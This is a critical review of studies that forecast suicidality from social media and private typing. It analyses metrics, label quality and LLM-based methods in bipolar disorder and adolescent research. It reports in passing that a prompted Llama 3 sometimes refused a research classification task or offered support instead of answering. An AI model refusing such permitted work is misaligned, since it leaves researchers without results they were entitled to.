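The weighted averages don't show how well the model does on the levels that matter most. A model that missed all 99 sequences leading to an attempt-level post would lose only 1.7 points of weighted recall. Recall for each level would show what share of that level's sequences the model found. For the two-level test, recall for the higher level is the same as sensitivity.

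The paper does not report recall for each level, and its appendix covers only the grading guidelines, the model's settings and some statistical comparisons. The team could get these figures, because the program that DSAIL-SKKU released prints precision and recall for every level. Outsiders can't easily calculate them, since three of the paper's authors must approve each request for the data.

The reported scores allow a rough estimate of the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value for two levels. If the recall and F1 came from a single test on all 5,961 sequences, only one set of counts would fit. The model would have correctly flagged about 128 of the 905 sequences that led to a higher level, missed the other 777, and wrongly flagged about 27 others. Its sensitivity would be about 14%, and its positive predictive value about 83%. However, these counts imply a weighted precision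 of about 86, and the paper reports 82.37. Uneven results across the five test parts could explain the difference, and the real sensitivity could then be a few points higher. Even so, the model probably missed most of the months in which someone posted suicidal content.

The same estimate suggests that the model's few alarms were usually right. Recall does not measure this, so readers need the predictive values too. In this dataset, a negative predictive value of 85% would be no better than chance, because 85% of sequences led to the lowest level.

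Weighted precision is a poor substitute for these values. If a model never predicts a level, its precision for that level is undefined, because the calculation would divide by zero. The DSAIL-SKKU program counts undefined precision as a perfect score. Under that setting, the rule that always predicts the lowest level would have a weighted precision of 87.1, higher than the full model's 81.84. If undefined precision counted as zero, the rule would get 71.9. The paper does not report which setting produced its published results.

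Lee and colleagues also report none of the four things that Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting: the AUC, a calibration plot (predicted against observed risks), a measure of whether using the model leads to better decisions, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. A calibration plot would be especially useful because the training method pushes the model's probabilities away from true risks.

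### How reliable are the small differences?

One odd result in the table suggests how much the scores can vary. Combining levels should make the forecasts more accurate, since it removes mistakes such as confusing behaviour with an attempt and creates no new ones. If the researchers had simply combined the top two levels in their four-level forecasts, at least 86.58% would have been right. Their three-level model was right only 84.47% of the time. The released code trains a new model for each version of the test, so retraining on an easier problem apparently lowered accuracy by at least two points. That drop is larger than the model's 1.8-point lead over the rule on four levels.

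This makes it hard to interpret the ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the model to see how much each one contributed.

| Version (four levels) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.58 | 82.30 |
| Without the method for balancing the two tasks | 83.78 | 80.95 |
| Without the LSTMs | 87.19 | 81.69 |
| Without labels for physical complaints and psychosis | 86.40 | 81.77 |
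| Without mood labels | 80.27 | 79.35 |
| Without any symptom labels | 84.50 | 81.62 |

Lee and colleagues also report that performance fell when they replaced their time-based attention with a standard form. They conclude that every component helps, and that mood and physical symptoms complement each other. But most of the differences in F1 are well under one point. Without the LSTMs, which are supposed to capture the order of the posts, the model was right slightly more often.

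The results for symptoms are also hard to reconcile. Compared with using no symptom labels, adding only the mood labels raised F1 by 0.15, adding only the labels for physical complaints and psychosis lowered it by 2.27, and adding both raised it by 0.68. Chance differences between training runs are a simpler explanation than a real interaction between the two kinds of label, though an interaction is possible. In the released code, the symptom task cannot directly improve the forecast.

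The paper gives no ranges or standard deviations for these scores. It reports that the full model was significantly better than C-CNN in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. If the pairs were the five test parts, the usual two-sided version of that test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the full model scored higher on all five. The reported p-value is below 0.05, so the researchers must have used a one-sided test or compared something else, such as individual sequences. The sequences overlap, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. On three levels, SDM was a stronger rival than C-CNN, and the full model's F1 was only 0.55 points higher than SDM's.

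### Longer forecast windows

Lee and colleagues show performance declining over longer forecast windows in a graph, without giving the figures. They attribute the decline to rapid mood changes, but a rule that always predicts the lowest risk level would also get worse, because that level is less common in longer windows. If the lowest level's share fell from 84.8% to 80%, the rule's weighted F1 would drop from 77.9 to 71.1, and at 75% it would be 64.3. The model's score could therefore fall a good deal even if its advantage over the rule stayed the same. To find out how far ahead the posts help predict risk, the researchers would need to compare the model with the rule at every window length.

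The researchers also chose the final combination, six months of posts and a one-month forecast, because it scored best. They do not mention using separate data to choose it. If they used the same test parts that produced the main results, those results are slightly too high, because the best of several scores tends to be partly due to luck.

### A later post is not an attempt or a death

The scores measure how well the model predicted the way readers would grade someone's later posts. Even a perfect score would not show that it could predict suicide attempts or deaths by suicide, because nobody followed up the 818 people to find out what happened to them.

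The "attempt" level is the easiest to misread because it includes requests for help after an attempt, as well as wills, and a post may appear after the events it describes. A correct forecast of this level could therefore mean that someone later wrote about an attempt that happened before the forecast. The level would not include people who made an attempt but never wrote about it, and people who died by suicide could not write about it afterwards.

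There are also too few of these sequences to measure performance well. The 99 sequences are split over five test parts, with about 20 in each. If a model identified 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be about 27% to 73%. The real uncertainty would be greater, because several sequences can come from one person and share most of their posts.

The lowest risk level is large enough, but it combines posts with no sign of risk and posts that mention a risk factor, so the scores cannot show whether the model can tell the two apart.

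Grading errors can also affect the scores. If the posts the psychiatrists checked had the same mix of levels as the full dataset, they disagreed with the annotators on about 7% of posts, which is about four times the model's lead in recall over always predicting the lowest level. Each month takes the grade of its most serious post, so one misgraded post can change the month's grade.

It is also unclear which forums the later posts came from. The main text says the researchers collected posts from r/SuicideWatch as well as the three bipolar forums, but the appendix and the dataset's description mention only the bipolar forums. If r/SuicideWatch was left out, someone who posted there during a crisis could be recorded at the lowest level for that month.

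The self-reported diagnoses add further uncertainty about who has bipolar disorder and who the results apply to. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues, 2021) estimated the characteristics of almost 20,000 Reddit users who reported a bipolar diagnosis. Most were young or middle-aged adults in the United States, with slightly more women than men, and many reported other mental health diagnoses too. Lee and colleagues cite this study when explaining how they selected people, but don't report the ages, genders or countries of their own group. Nobody can therefore check whether the model works equally well for men and women, for example.

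### Months without posts

The paper does not explain what counts as the correct forecast for a month without posts. The code does not show this either, because it loads outcomes that the researchers had already assigned.

The number of sequences suggests that the researchers kept months without posts, assuming they moved the window forward one post at a time. If they had dropped those months, each person's first three posts could not have produced a sequence, because a sequence would have needed three posts to read and at least one later post to grade. To get 5,961 sequences from 7,592 posts by 818 people, at least half of those people would have to have posted only once or twice. Almost every later post by the others would also have to have been followed by another within a month. That is possible but unlikely. If the researchers kept the months without posts, they could easily have reached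 the total, since one sequence for every post from a person's third onwards would give at least 5,956.

This suggests that months without posts were included, presumably at the lowest level, although moving the window forward a day at a time could also produce as many sequences. If those months were included, some of the model's forecasts of low suicidality were counted as correct even though nothing was known about the person that month. Including them would also put more cases in the lowest level and so raise the score of any model that usually forecasts that level.

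### Errors in the data analysis

The paper's survival analysis treats 180 days without a post as the end of a person's survival. Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates how many people in a study are still alive at each point in time. When someone leaves a study early, the method counts them as alive up to their last contact and then removes them from the calculation. A Reddit user who stops posting has left early in this sense, so counting them as a death treats missing data as the outcome.

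The researchers take their curves to match the clinical finding that suicide risk is higher in bipolar II. That finding is also less settled than they suggest, since Tondo and Baldessarini found about the same risk in bipolar I and bipolar II. The forecasting model does not depend on the survival analysis, so problems with that analysis do not affect the model's scores.

Separately, the results for irritability are contradictory. According to the text, irritability was higher before months with suicidal posts, but its figure in the table is −6.07, and a negative number there means that something was less common before those months. The same figure appears in the appendix, so it is probably not a simple typing error in one table.

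Other evidence in the paper is mixed. People who were about to post suicidal content used more angry words, which fits the text. But a post is labelled irritable only when irritability is its most prominent mood, and this group's posts were more often labelled depressed. Someone who was both irritable and depressed could easily have fewer posts labelled irritable, which would fit the sign. Without the data, it is impossible to tell whether the sign or the text is wrong, so the study is not reliable evidence that irritability warns of suicidal posts.

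Some of the smaller differences are also doubtful. The researchers compared the two groups on 38 features, and at their threshold of p < 0.05, about two would appear significant by chance alone. People who were about to post suicidal content wrote slightly more about family and slightly less about work. The researchers connect these results to family conflict and unemployment, although word counts don't measure employment. The larger differences, such as this group's more frequent use of "I", are more credible. De Choudhury and colleagues had found the same pattern among people who went on to post in r/SuicideWatch.

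### What "clinically validated" means

Lee and colleagues describe their dataset as "clinically validated by psychiatrists". Two psychiatrists graded 212 of the posts, and their grades largely agreed with the annotators'. This is a useful check on the labels, but the psychiatrists did not examine the people who wrote the posts, confirm their diagnoses or assess any of the model's forecasts.

The researchers acknowledge that judging suicidality from social media can be subjective, that the characteristics of the users, the annotators and the platform may bias the data, and that people on other platforms may write differently from those on Reddit. They also note that models based on social media can perform poorly in clinical settings, and they plan to test theirs on medical records. Yet they suggest using the model to monitor people whom clinics often miss, such as minorities and people without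 insurance. The paper does not report how the model performed for either group, so its results do not directly support this use.

The study does show that past posts contain some information about later posted suicidality, even for people the model has never seen. No one's posts were used in both training and testing, and the model was still right more often than a rule that always predicts the lowest level, with both four and two levels of suicidality. To beat that rule, it had to correctly identify some of the months with suicidal posts, and do so more often than it raised false alarms. The published scores do not show how much of that information goes beyond the tendency of people who have posted about suicide to do so again.

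## Do newer language models forecast better?

Lee and colleagues used a language model, Sentence-BERT, only to convert posts into numbers. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, learn from far more text and can follow written instructions. Researchers now often use LLMs to judge the mental state expressed in existing posts, but have rarely tested them on forecasting. In the closest test, on a forum for Dutch teenagers, an older and smaller kind of model made the best forecasts.

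### How researchers apply a large language model

The simplest method is prompting. A researcher gives the model a person's posts in date order and asks, for example, whether the person will post about suicidal thoughts in the next month. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the posts, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) uses examples that include scores for helpful and harmful states of mind and labels for changes in mood. Prompting needs little labelled data, which helps when severe outcomes are rare.

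Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples, which changes its weights. Researchers often replace the part that produces text with a layer that gives a probability for each class. Fine-tuning can fit a model closely to one task, but it needs enough examples, and Lee and colleagues had only 99 sequences that led to an attempt-level post.

An LLM can also extract evidence for a second model. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had three LLMs vote on the main psychological states in each post, then trained ordinary classifiers on the results to detect changes in mood. Researchers can inspect the second model's inputs and train it on the outcome they care about, but any mistakes by the LLMs carry over into its predictions.

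### Forecasting a first suicidal post

*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can forecast a person's first suicidal post. The study used more than 37,000 posts, and the replies to them, from De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support forum for people aged 12 to 18. It did not select for bipolar disorder.

The researchers first needed a way to find suicidal posts. Two master's students labelled posts that had suicide-related tags, judging that 569 described the writer's own suicidality and 138 did not. The researchers added 1,300 random posts without such tags or certain related phrases. They then fine-tuned Llama 3, an LLM with 8 billion parameters (internal weights), to identify the suicidal posts. Its sensitivity was 91% and its positive predictive value was 92%. Without fine-tuning, the best prompt had a sensitivity of only 34%, partly because the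 model often refused to answer. Adding the Columbia scale's criteria to the prompt did not help.

Blum and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on the whole forum. It flagged posts by 284 users and none by another 7,256. For the 284, the researchers kept only what each person had written before their first flagged post. In testing, the model missed about 9% of suicidal posts, and the paper does not make clear whether the model also screened replies.

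The forecasting model, EARLY-SIB, is designed much like Lee and colleagues' model. BERTje, a Dutch language model from 2019, converts up to 30 of a person's posts and replies into numbers, which pass through an LSTM and an attention layer. A second copy of BERTje processes the titles and tags of the discussions the person joined. The researchers compared EARLY-SIB with zero-shot Llama 3 and with a design that other researchers had used to detect depression.

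| Method | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.52 | 54% | 4% |
| Llama 3, three latest posts or replies | 0.55 | 14% | 9% |
| Llama 3, titles and tags | 0.57 | 21% | 9% |
| Earlier depression design | 0.67 | 71% | 7% |
| EARLY-SIB | 0.73 | 71% | 10% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that always forecasts the more common outcome gets 0.5. EARLY-SIB's score implies a specificity of about 75%. Across the forum's 7,540 users, it would flag roughly 2,000 people, of whom 200 (10%) would later write a suicidal post, compared with 3.8% of all users and about 1.5% of those it left unflagged. Earlier posts therefore seem to contain some information about later suicidal ones, even when the person has not openly mentioned suicide before.

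Blum and colleagues found that EARLY-SIB, a small trained model, beat Llama 3, a small LLM that they prompted but did not fine-tune for forecasting. This is little evidence of how well a current LLM would do, because Llama 3 is far weaker than the LLMs available in late 2026. Llama 3 also received less information than EARLY-SIB. It was given either a few recent texts or a list of titles and tags, while EARLY-SIB used up to 30 texts as well as titles and tags. Llama 3 sometimes refused to answer, and sometimes offered the writer support instead of making a forecast.

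The study also made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. For people who went on to write a suicidal post, the input stopped just before that post. In most of these cases, the post or reply that contributed most to the forecast came in the ten days before the suicidal post, and in 23% it came less than a day before. A moderator would not know when to run the model, and might have only hours to act on the result.

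The outcome is also loosely defined. The forecast has no time limit, so people who stay on the forum longer have more chances to write something that counts. The annotators counted descriptions of past suicidality too, so if a teenager wrote about recovering from a crisis two years earlier, a forecast of suicidality would count as correct even if their current risk had not changed.

### Grading posts and finding evidence

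Most newer research detects suicidality in existing posts. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) graded 1,635 Reddit-style social media posts by 153 people at four levels, from indicator to attempt. They used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, rather than an LLM that generates text. Their weighted F1 was 80.9 out of 100, close to Lee and colleagues' 82.3, but it was a much larger improvement over always choosing the lowest level. That rule would score 77.9 on Lee and colleagues' data but only about 20 on Hu and colleagues' data, where the published figures imply that about 37% of posts were at the lowest level. Hu and colleagues' model still missed 36% of attempt-level posts.

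A second part of the system selects phrases that support each grade, with an F1 of 76. A third identifies 19 risk factors, such as substance use, and five protective factors, such as a sense of responsibility, but its average F1 was only 56. If the system gives a post the lowest grade, it automatically reports no evidence of suicidality. This keeps its outputs consistent, but when that grade is too low, a person won't see the phrases that might have led them to question it.

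A forecasting model could use these outputs to track how someone's problems and sources of support change over months. Hu and colleagues did not test this, so their study is evidence only about detection.

### Competitions on suicidality and change

Much of this research comes from CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. It runs shared tasks, in which teams analyse the same data and compare results. According to Blum and colleagues, the 2021 task used posts by people who had attempted suicide, but these posts may already have mentioned suicide openly. The 2022 task introduced the detection of "moments of change" in a person's posts over time (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*). The 2024 task returned to suicidality, but it was a detection task, in which teams used LLMs to find evidence of risk in posts (Chim, Tsakalidis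 and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*). Later tasks have dealt with mental state more broadly.

*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that supplied teams with 437 posts from 40 Reddit timelines. Teams had to find evidence of helpful and harmful states of mind, score the writer's well-being from 1 to 10, and summarise each post and timeline. All 14 teams that submitted results used LLMs for at least one of these tasks. The most accurate well-being scores had a mean squared error of 1.92, or a typical error of about 1.4 points. Always guessing 7, the most common score in the training data, gave a mean squared error of 7.30.

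The organisers' tests suggest that a longer posting history can make a model's estimates better or worse. They prompted Llama 3.1, another LLM with 8 billion parameters, with either one post or five, made up of that post and recent ones. The extra posts reduced its mean squared error from 4.67 to 1.67 when the writer was seriously impaired, but raised it from 3.20 to 7.06 when the writer was doing well. This could happen if earlier distress lowered the model's scores in general. People with bipolar disorder recover between episodes, so such a model might keep rating someone as unwell after an episode had ended. The best teams also found evidence of harmful states more reliably than evidence of helpful ones, such as coping.

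These results do not show how well the strongest LLMs perform. Tseriotou and colleagues banned teams from sending posts to outside providers to protect the people who wrote them, so the teams ran models on their own systems. Many of these models were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

The 2026 task returned to moments of change. Teams had to detect both sudden switches and gradual escalations, then summarise how the changes unfolded (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). CLPsych's call for participants also emphasised the states of mind that lead up to a change. Studying these is closer to forecasting, but the timelines given to teams already included the changes, so the task still tested detection. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues came first at identifying the elements of people's states of mind and fourth at detecting change.

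### Language and diagnosis in bipolar disorder

Research on bipolar disorder has mostly described people's language or tried to identify the disorder. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of 9,164 people who said they had bipolar disorder with those of 6,173 people who reported depression and 45,117 other users. The study used Llama 3.1 to extract the date of diagnosis from people's own statements, and the model was right in 75% of cases.

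The researchers compared posts written 7 to 45 months before diagnosis with those from the month of diagnosis and the six months after it. In the bipolar group, 200 of 244 topics changed differently than among other users. People in this group wrote more about mental disorders, medicines, hospital care and family, and less about everyday subjects such as cooking. Their posts also became more negative, though no more so than those of people with depression. Plank and Zlomuzica take the match between these changes and clinical descriptions as a sign that the users had the disorder. The match supports that view, but anyone just given the diagnosis, rightly or wrongly, would probably write more about it and its treatment.

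If people's language changes as much around diagnosis as this study suggests, a forecasting model trained on people who already have a diagnosis may work less well for those who are still undiagnosed. The study itself made no forecasts.

It also found a yearly cycle, with people discussing bipolar disorder more in October and November. A forecasting model could account for the season, but fewer than 5% of individual users showed a statistically significant cycle of any length. The researchers also could not distinguish mania from depression, a distinction that matters more for suicide risk.

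In *Beyond Architectures*, Hasan and Saquer (2025) report that several models could detect bipolar disorder in single Reddit posts with an F1 of about 98%. But the researchers labeled posts from r/bipolar as "bipolar" and posts from forums such as r/depression or r/geopolitics as "non-bipolar". The models therefore learned which forum a post came from, and the cleaning steps listed in the paper do not remove the word "bipolar".

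Hasan and Saquer also compared contextual embeddings, which represent a word differently according to the words around it, with older embeddings that do not. Nearly all the models with older embeddings labelled every post as non-bipolar. A failure in training is a more likely cause than the lack of context, which is the researchers' explanation, because even simple word counts should help separate these forums. Contextual embeddings may well be better, but Lee and colleagues already used them, so the comparison adds little to forecasting.

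In 2024, Lee and several of the same colleagues built a model to detect bipolar disorder in people who had first been misdiagnosed with depression. According to Hasan and Saquer, the model combines text analysis with changes over time and detects mood swings as a related task. It could help identify people whom data from self-reported diagnoses largely misses. But it doesn't detect suicidality, so even a correct result would not show when someone was at risk.

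A December 2026 search of preprints found no newer study that forecasts suicidality in people with bipolar disorder. The search was not exhaustive and could have missed research that reuses Lee and colleagues' data.

### What better text analysis could improve

Lee and colleagues' model predicts how readers will grade a person's later posts, rather than whether the person will attempt suicide, and a more capable LLM would not solve that problem. Suppose 100 people attempt suicide and only 40 post about it. A perfect forecast of suicidal posts would give no warning for the other 60. If a better model flagged some of those 60, the scoring would count these correct warnings as false alarms. Training on such labels also steers a model towards finding people who write openly about suicide, whether or not they are in greater danger. An LLM could grade far more posts than human annotators, but it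 could not find out what happened to people who stopped posting.

Better text analysis could still extract more from existing posts. Lee and colleagues removed common words, possibly including "not", whereas an LLM can process the original sentence and is more likely to recognise a denial. Some distinctions remain difficult, however. Blum and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.96 overall but 0.88 on posts that mentioned suicide without describing the writer's own suicidality. It is even harder to test whether a model recognises irony, because annotators can misread it too.

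Newer models might also forecast better by using more of a person's posting history. On the Dutch forum, half of users had histories too long for BERT-based models, and a quarter had histories too long for Llama 3. Current LLMs accept much longer inputs, so they could compare a person's recent posts with those from before earlier episodes. Lee and colleagues found no benefit beyond six months of posts, and Blum and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 15 posts and replies. But both teams' models reduced each post to a single list of numbers before combining them, so an LLM that processed the full text might benefit more from a longer history.

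Newer language models are hard to test fairly on old posts. Lee and colleagues' data consists of public Reddit posts from 2008 to 2021, and many LLMs are trained on large collections of web text. An LLM's training data could therefore include the later posts it was supposed to forecast, which would inflate its score. A fair test would need posts written after the model's training ended.

LLMs can also give reasons for a forecast and quote passages as evidence, which would help a clinician notice when the model has misread a joke or a denial. However, a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Tseriotou and colleagues caution against assuming that the evidence in their task explains the well-being scores, and they advise clinical experts to review what the models extract.

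## Do forecasts from posts match clinical measures and events?

The forecasts described so far were all about later posts. Some researchers have instead compared what people write with other evidence, such as a questionnaire, a clinical assessment, a hospital stay or the date of an attempt. Models usually do worse in these tests, none of which used a sample made up of people with bipolar disorder.

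### Models trained on proxy labels

The sharpest drop in performance comes from research on schizophrenia. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained models to distinguish people with schizophrenia from other Twitter users. Clinical diagnoses are hard to obtain, so researchers in this field usually rely on proxy labels. Ernala and colleagues compared three:

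- **Affiliation:** 861 people who followed the account of a schizophrenia support organisation.
- **Self-report:** 412 people who had posted that they had a diagnosis.
- **Appraised self-report:** 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists judged to be genuine, after reading each one along with the ten posts before it and the ten after.

The comparison groups were similar Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia. The researchers trained a fourth model on Facebook or Twitter archives that 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers had agreed to share. They then tested all four models on another 20 patients and 9 volunteers from the same study.

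| Label used in training | AUC in cross-validation on the model's own dataset | AUC on the 29 patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to score healthy volunteers above patients. The affiliation model had the best results of the four on its own data, but it identified only 2 of the 20 patients.

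The model's errors reflected the associations it had learned. Terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "help" raised its scores because people who follow a support organisation often discuss these subjects. Some of these people are probably carers, clinicians or campaigners. The patients wrote much less about the illness, and one posted mostly about travel and hobbies. The model had also learned to associate swearing with the comparison group, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. Psychiatrists appraised the self-reports, which removed doubtful cases but could not add patients who never announce a diagnosis.

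The change of platform may account for some of the drop. All the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues considered the two platforms interchangeable because a measure of word similarity gave 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. But high similarity doesn't guarantee that a model will work on another group, since the same kind of measure also gave 0.98 between the self-report group and the patients, and the self-report model still failed. The fourth model also had an advantage because it was trained on people from the same study. Finally, the test included only 29 people, so an AUC of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.74.

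Lee and colleagues also relied on self-reported diagnoses. Their model did not have to identify who had bipolar disorder, so it could not fail in exactly this way. However, they trained it on posts from people who discuss their diagnosis on a public forum, and patients who keep theirs private may write differently before a crisis.

### Suicidal thoughts reported in questionnaires

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, compared posts with people's own answers about suicidality. They recruited American adults through a website for paid online tasks. The final group of 1,002 people completed a questionnaire version of the Columbia scale and agreed to share up to a year of Facebook posts. In this group, 361 people reported at least a wish to be dead or some suicidal thoughts, and 132 of them also reported a method,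 an intention or a plan.

A model that predicted these answers directly from the posts had an AUC of 0.62 for any suicidal thoughts and 0.63 for the more serious group. A second model first predicted personality traits, then problems such as loneliness and worry, then depression and anxiety, and finally suicidality. Its AUCs were 0.75 and 0.70. This model used people's answers about the intermediate risk factors only in training. In testing, it received only the posts, so the improvement did not come from extra information about the people it assessed.

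Even so, some of the signal may have little to do with state of mind. People with suicidal thoughts were younger (mean age 34.6, against 38.3) and had lower incomes. If ages in both groups followed a bell curve, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.59, close to the first model's 0.62. Language gives clues to age, so comparing the model with one that uses only age and income would help to show what the posts add.

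Few of the posts mentioned suicide. In one test, the second model correctly identified 33 people with suicidal thoughts. Ophir and colleagues searched these people's posts for words about suicide, killing and dying and found 72 uses, but only one was in a message directly about suicide. Lee and colleagues' annotators would probably have put almost all of these posts at the lowest level. A model can apparently find people who don't write openly about suicide, which is encouraging for prediction. But the result also suggests that labels based on posts miss many people who would report suicidal thoughts if asked.

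The test used people who were not in the training data but came from the same source. Of the 1,985 participants who passed the quality checks, 335 had posted nothing in the year and another 648 had posted fewer than ten times. These people had too few posts for the model to assess, which left only about half of the participants.

### SAIPH, from Twitter to surveys

The Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic (SAIPH) is one of the few finished models that researchers later tested on people from a different source. In *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (2020), Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues built it from public tweets without asking the writers for consent. Neural networks score each tweet for states such as hopelessness, loneliness, stress and insomnia. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then turns these scores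 into an overall risk score.

The SAIPH model was trained on tweets from 283 people who had tweeted about their own suicidal thoughts and 2,655 who had not. In a test on other users, it predicted suicidal tweets from tweets posted at least a day earlier, with an AUC of 0.88. The AUC was 0.80 for people who posted only one suicidal tweet. As in most forecasting research, the outcome was a tweet rather than a clinical measure or event.

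*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024) compared SAIPH's scores with survey answers from 159 students at a Canadian university and 307 people in a national survey, all of whom had agreed to share their tweets. The outcome was one question about the past week from a longer depression questionnaire. In the national survey, the mildest positive answer included feeling that life is empty, which is a low threshold for suicidality.

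When SAIPH's scores were based on 12 days of tweets, they matched the answers more closely among people who posted more per day. This interaction was statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03), but in the national survey it was not significant for windows of two to eleven days. Kaminsky and colleagues tested many window lengths without correcting for the number of tests, so these two p-values are fairly weak evidence. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 99 of the students had tweets in the 12-day window, so the analysis also used less data than the headline numbers suggest.

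The researchers also used the surveys to test whether SAIPH's scores changed along with a person's suicidal thoughts. Of 109 people who answered more than once, only 35 changed their answer about suicidal thoughts. When the surveys were no more than two weeks apart, a rise in scores tended to accompany a rise in suicidal thoughts, but the correlation was weak (rank correlation 0.27, p = 0.04) and again came from one of several time windows the researchers tried.

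SAIPH's scores were associated with perceived stress but not with depression or anxiety. This is a concern for its use in bipolar disorder, because depression severity predicted suicidal thoughts in Macellaro and colleagues' patients.

### Private typing by adolescents

Public posts are only a small part of what people write. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) reports on adolescents at raised risk of suicide who installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones, including private messages, searches and notes. The two main groups had 208 and 257 members aged 13 to 18, who together typed more than six million entries. The main analysis covered the 140 and 184 members who had typed enough. The researchers also assessed each person's history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

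The researchers made a list of suicide-related terms, including the slang and deliberate misspellings that teenagers use. In each group, the odds that an entry contained such language were about a third higher for adolescents with a history of suicidality than for those without. Current suicidal thoughts were also associated with more of this language, but the difference was smaller.

The association was weak largely because most of the flagged entries were not about the writer's own current danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries the list flagged in the first group and judged that 53% were about suicide. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidality. The odds of an entry of this last kind were 3.3 times as high in adolescents with a history of suicidality as in those without, while jokes were about equally common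 in both.

An LLM could do some of this sorting. When Bloom and colleagues passed the flagged entries to GPT-4o mini, the odds ratio for a history of suicidality rose from 1.33 to 2.70 in the first group. The LLM still missed about a third of the genuine, current entries, and two-thirds of the entries it picked were wrongly selected. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the researchers did not fine-tune it, so current LLMs could well do better.

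These results concern past and current suicidality. Bloom and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicide-related language, if any, predict short-term risk. Collecting what people type privately would also be far more intrusive than collecting their public posts. About 12% of the suicide-related entries were typed in apps such as browsers and notes, where the writer was probably not addressing anyone.

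### Before a hospital stay

A hospital admission for a suicidal crisis is a stronger outcome than a questionnaire answer because it is a dated event. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examines the typing of five adolescents from the same research project in the weeks before such an admission. Four had attempted suicide, and the fifth had suicidal intent. The app captured some typing on 96% of the days before admission, while the adolescents answered the project's phone surveys on only 33%.

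In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative messages were more frequent in the last ten days than the person's average over the whole study. The rise in suicide-related language was greatest in the last five days. One adolescent used it at 11 times their usual rate on the day before admission. Another attempted suicide without such a rise.

Similar rises occurred at other times, so an alarm based on them would also have gone off outside the crises. Treves and colleagues judged the patterns from graphs rather than with a statistical test. Because they had no comparison group of adolescents who stayed out of hospital, the study cannot show how often the signal would be false. One of the five had joined only ten days before admission, so that person's average came mostly from the period after the crisis.

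Two clinicians also read the entries from the last ten days and noticed conflicts with other people and stress at school that the automated topic analysis had missed. It missed them mostly because it processed each message without the surrounding conversation.

An earlier study, *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021), examined the Google search histories of 43 consenting patients aged 15 to 30. Their medical records confirmed 63 hospital stays for suicidality. In the three months before a stay, 27 of the 43 made searches related to suicide. More than half of those 27 made all these searches at least four weeks before admission, so the searches would have been a poor guide to when the crisis would come.

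Moon and colleagues did not build a model or include a comparison group. They read the patients' clinical records before classifying the searches, which probably helped them interpret ambiguous searches but could also have led them to see connections that a reader without the records would not.

### Attempts and deaths

*Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest test against actual suicide attempts, the CLPsych 2021 shared task. People who had survived an attempt donated their tweets, and relatives donated the tweets of people who had died by suicide. Other volunteers supplied tweets for comparison. Donors gave the dates of attempts in a questionnaire. The teams had to work inside a secure computer system that prevented them from copying the data out.

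The organisers had data on 250 people with a dated suicide attempt and some tweets from before it. Only 97 of them had tweeted publicly in the six months before the attempt, and 68 in the last 30 days. A model using the last month's public tweets would therefore have had no data for almost three-quarters of these people.

The organisers matched each remaining person with someone of the same gender and similar age who had posted about as much but had not attempted suicide. They held back 22 people to test forecasts from 30 days of tweets, and 30 people to test forecasts from six months of tweets. On the 30-day test, four of the five teams had AUCs between 0.26 and 0.68. With 11 people in each group, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.25 and 0.75 in 95% of tests, so none of these four results is clearly different from chance.

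*Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts* (2021) reports one team's best results as F1 and F2 scores. F2 gives more weight than F1 to finding everyone who had the outcome. With groups of equal size, only one set of counts fits each result, and readers can compare the results with those of a rule that flags everyone.

| Method | People with an attempt flagged | People without an attempt flagged | F1 | F2 |
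|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, 30 days | 10 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0.741 | 0.833 |
| Flag everyone, 30 days | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Best model, six months | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0.737 | 0.843 |
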